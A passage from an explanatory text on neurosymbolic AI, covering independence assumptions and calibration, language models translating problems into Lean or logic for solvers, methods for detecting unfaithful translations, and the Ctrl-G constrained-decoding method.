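On the task with a shortcut, no method can be expected to get more than half the digits right on average, so calibration error is the more useful measure. The even-spread method lowers it from 55 to between 7 and 10. The third row shows that dropping independence isn't enough without the new training method. On the task without a shortcut, however, both networks trained with the even-spread method got fewer digits right (75.7% and 88.8%) than the independent network trained with the usual method (99.9%). A designer therefore has to know whether a task has shortcuts before choosing a training method.

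In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) argue that independence helps networks learn. In their experiments it prevented a "winner-take-all" effect, in which one of several acceptable combinations gets all the probability. They trace earlier criticism of independence to a non-standard training method that leaves out negative examples. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the paper's main test was the task without a shortcut. The table fits both views, because independence does no harm on that task but makes the network badly overconfident on the other task.

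A designer can also keep the fast independent model and add a hidden variable. For example, if a coin flip determines whether the digits are (2, 3) or (3, 2), they are independent once we know the result, just as the circuit's components were once we knew whether there had been a power surge. Training several independent networks and averaging their outputs has a similar effect. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images, to represent dependencies between concepts. Van Krieken and colleagues report that this model did significantly better than independent models on Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark.

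### Language models that write for a solver

A neurosymbolic predictor needs someone to choose the concepts and write the rules. A language model can do this instead by translating a problem from English into formal statements, a process called autoformalization. A solver then derives the answer. The derivation can be as reliable as any in the previous sections and can come with a certificate, but it proves only that the answer follows from the translation.

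*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists mistakes that models make when they translate text into logic. They leave a parenthesis open, invent a premise, or omit "for all". They may also write "like" in one statement and "likes" in another, which the solver treats as two unrelated relations. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that don't run from those that run but mean the wrong thing. The second kind is harder to notice because the solver still returns an answer, but to a different question. Sometimes no single translation is right because the English sentence is ambiguous, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out.

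In the largest recent measurement, *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had language models translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, the proof-checking program. A translation counted as acceptable if Lean could process it and two language models both judged that it matched the original.

Their best system at first was an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Lean could process 87.2% of the agent's translations, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that Lean could process but the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong, or 23.8% of all the statements.

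These errors are easy to miss. In one case, the textbook says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity, so the translated statement is false.

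Lean's error messages helped the model produce more correct translations, but also more incorrect ones that Lean could process. Without any tools, the model produced 54 translations that Lean could process, of which the judges accepted 45. With error messages, it produced 203, of which the judges accepted 127, so the number that Lean could process but the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing until the errors disappear can end up with a valid Lean statement that means something different from the original.

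### Detecting a wrong translation

Checking the solver's answer often doesn't reveal a translation error. Suppose a model translates the circuit problem but leaves out the reading G = 12. If we ask whether any combination of faults is possible, the answer is "yes" for both translations, although the correct one allows 27 worlds and the faulty one allows 28.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, collected translations that run and give the expected answer but aren't equivalent to a reference translation. They tested equivalence by using a solver called Z3 to check whether any world satisfied one translation but not the other. Since a reference isn't available in practice, they also trained a language model to judge a translation using only the original problem.

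They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Look at the solver's answer | 0.500 |
| Translate back into English and compare | 0.578 |
| Translate five times and see how often the results agree | 0.863 |
| Trained judge | 0.961 |

The first score has to be 0.5 because every pair of translations compared gives the same answer. The score for translating back comes from a smaller set of 488 translations, on which a version of the trained judge scored 0.950. Some test problems also appeared in the training data under other names, but the judge still scored 0.955 without them. A more basic limit is that "correct" here means equivalent to one reference, which may itself be a debatable reading of the problem.

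*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds a step to back-translation. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Rules that failed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. Passing doesn't prove that a translation is correct, because the model may misunderstand a phrase the same way each time.

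Zhang and colleagues found that judges become less useful as translators improve. They tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as translators without tools, using GPT-5.2 as the only judge. Lean could process 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations, and the judge accepted 83.3% for each model, compared with 20.7% for GPT-5.2 without tools. A separate review of the 54 rejected translations classified only 4 as real errors.

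The reason is the same arithmetic as in the cancer screening problem. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of all translations are bad, 79% of the rejected ones are bad, but if only 1% of all translations are bad, that share falls to 8%.

These results probably somewhat overstate the new models' performance. The textbooks are freely available online, so the models may have seen them in training. Claude Opus 5.5 also did part of the review, including for its own translations. On earlier cases, the same review process had missed about one error in six. Nobody checked the translations that the judge accepted.

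### The case for keeping exact reasoning

In the 2025 talk *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Guy Van den Broeck argued that exact algorithms will still be needed if language models keep improving. He describes exact algorithms as correct on every problem they can handle, but limited in scope and often too slow, while language models can attempt anything and are correct on many problems. He proposes using them together.

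His main example is Ctrl-G, a system that makes a language model's text obey a constraint, such as containing certain words in a certain order. The model writes one token at a time and can't know whether the rest of the sentence will work out. Ctrl-G applies conditioning to each choice:

P(next token | text so far, constraint) is proportional to P(next token | text so far) × P(constraint | text so far, next token)

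The language model supplies the first factor. The second requires summing over every possible continuation of the text, and for 20 more tokens there are more continuations than atoms in the universe. Ctrl-G therefore trains a simpler model to imitate the language model and uses it to compute the second factor. The simpler model is a hidden Markov process like those in Shai and colleagues' experiments, but with 32,768 hidden states.

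A program can check some constraints by following arrows in a diagram as it reads the text. For such a constraint, with m arrows and h hidden states, the exact sum over n future tokens takes a number of steps proportional to n × m × h². This number grows linearly with the length of the text rather than exponentially.

In one of his illustrations, the text so far is "It's a pain" and the constraint is that the sentence must not be toxic. The language model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 and "to" a probability of 0.1. The simpler model estimates that the probability of the sentence staying non-toxic is 0.1 after "in" and 0.8 after "to". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.03 for "in" and 0.08 for "to", so "to" becomes the better choice.

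If a token would make it impossible to meet the constraint, the second factor is zero and Ctrl-G never picks it. So the constraint works as a possibility set and the language model supplies the weights. The text is guaranteed to meet the constraint even if the simpler model imitates the language model poorly, though it will be clumsier. This guarantee covers constraints that a program can check exactly, such as which words appear, but not politeness, which another trained model has to estimate.

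Van den Broeck reports that Ctrl-G with a small language model did much better than GPT-4, a model more than 100 times larger, at editing text under constraints on length or key phrases. In his opening example, GPT-4.1-mini failed to write a sentence with "frisbee", "caught" and "dog" in that order.

The strongest evidence against him is that such comparisons quickly go out of date. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, access to Lean and the other tools raised GPT-5.2's share of accepted translations from about 20% to 58%, but the newer models reached 83% without tools. The experiments on belief states also show that a transformer can learn to approximate exact conditioning from examples alone, at least for small processes.

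Having the model write a complete sentence, checking it, and starting again if it fails gives the same guarantee without Ctrl-G. A program can check the order of three words almost instantly. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts all fail only once in 100,000 cases. This method needs an exact check but no exact sum over possible continuations. It becomes impractical when the model almost never meets the constraint by chance, for the same reason that simple sampling failed for the patient with 36 findings. For constraints like that, summing over all the continuations still saves a great deal of work, even with a strong language model.
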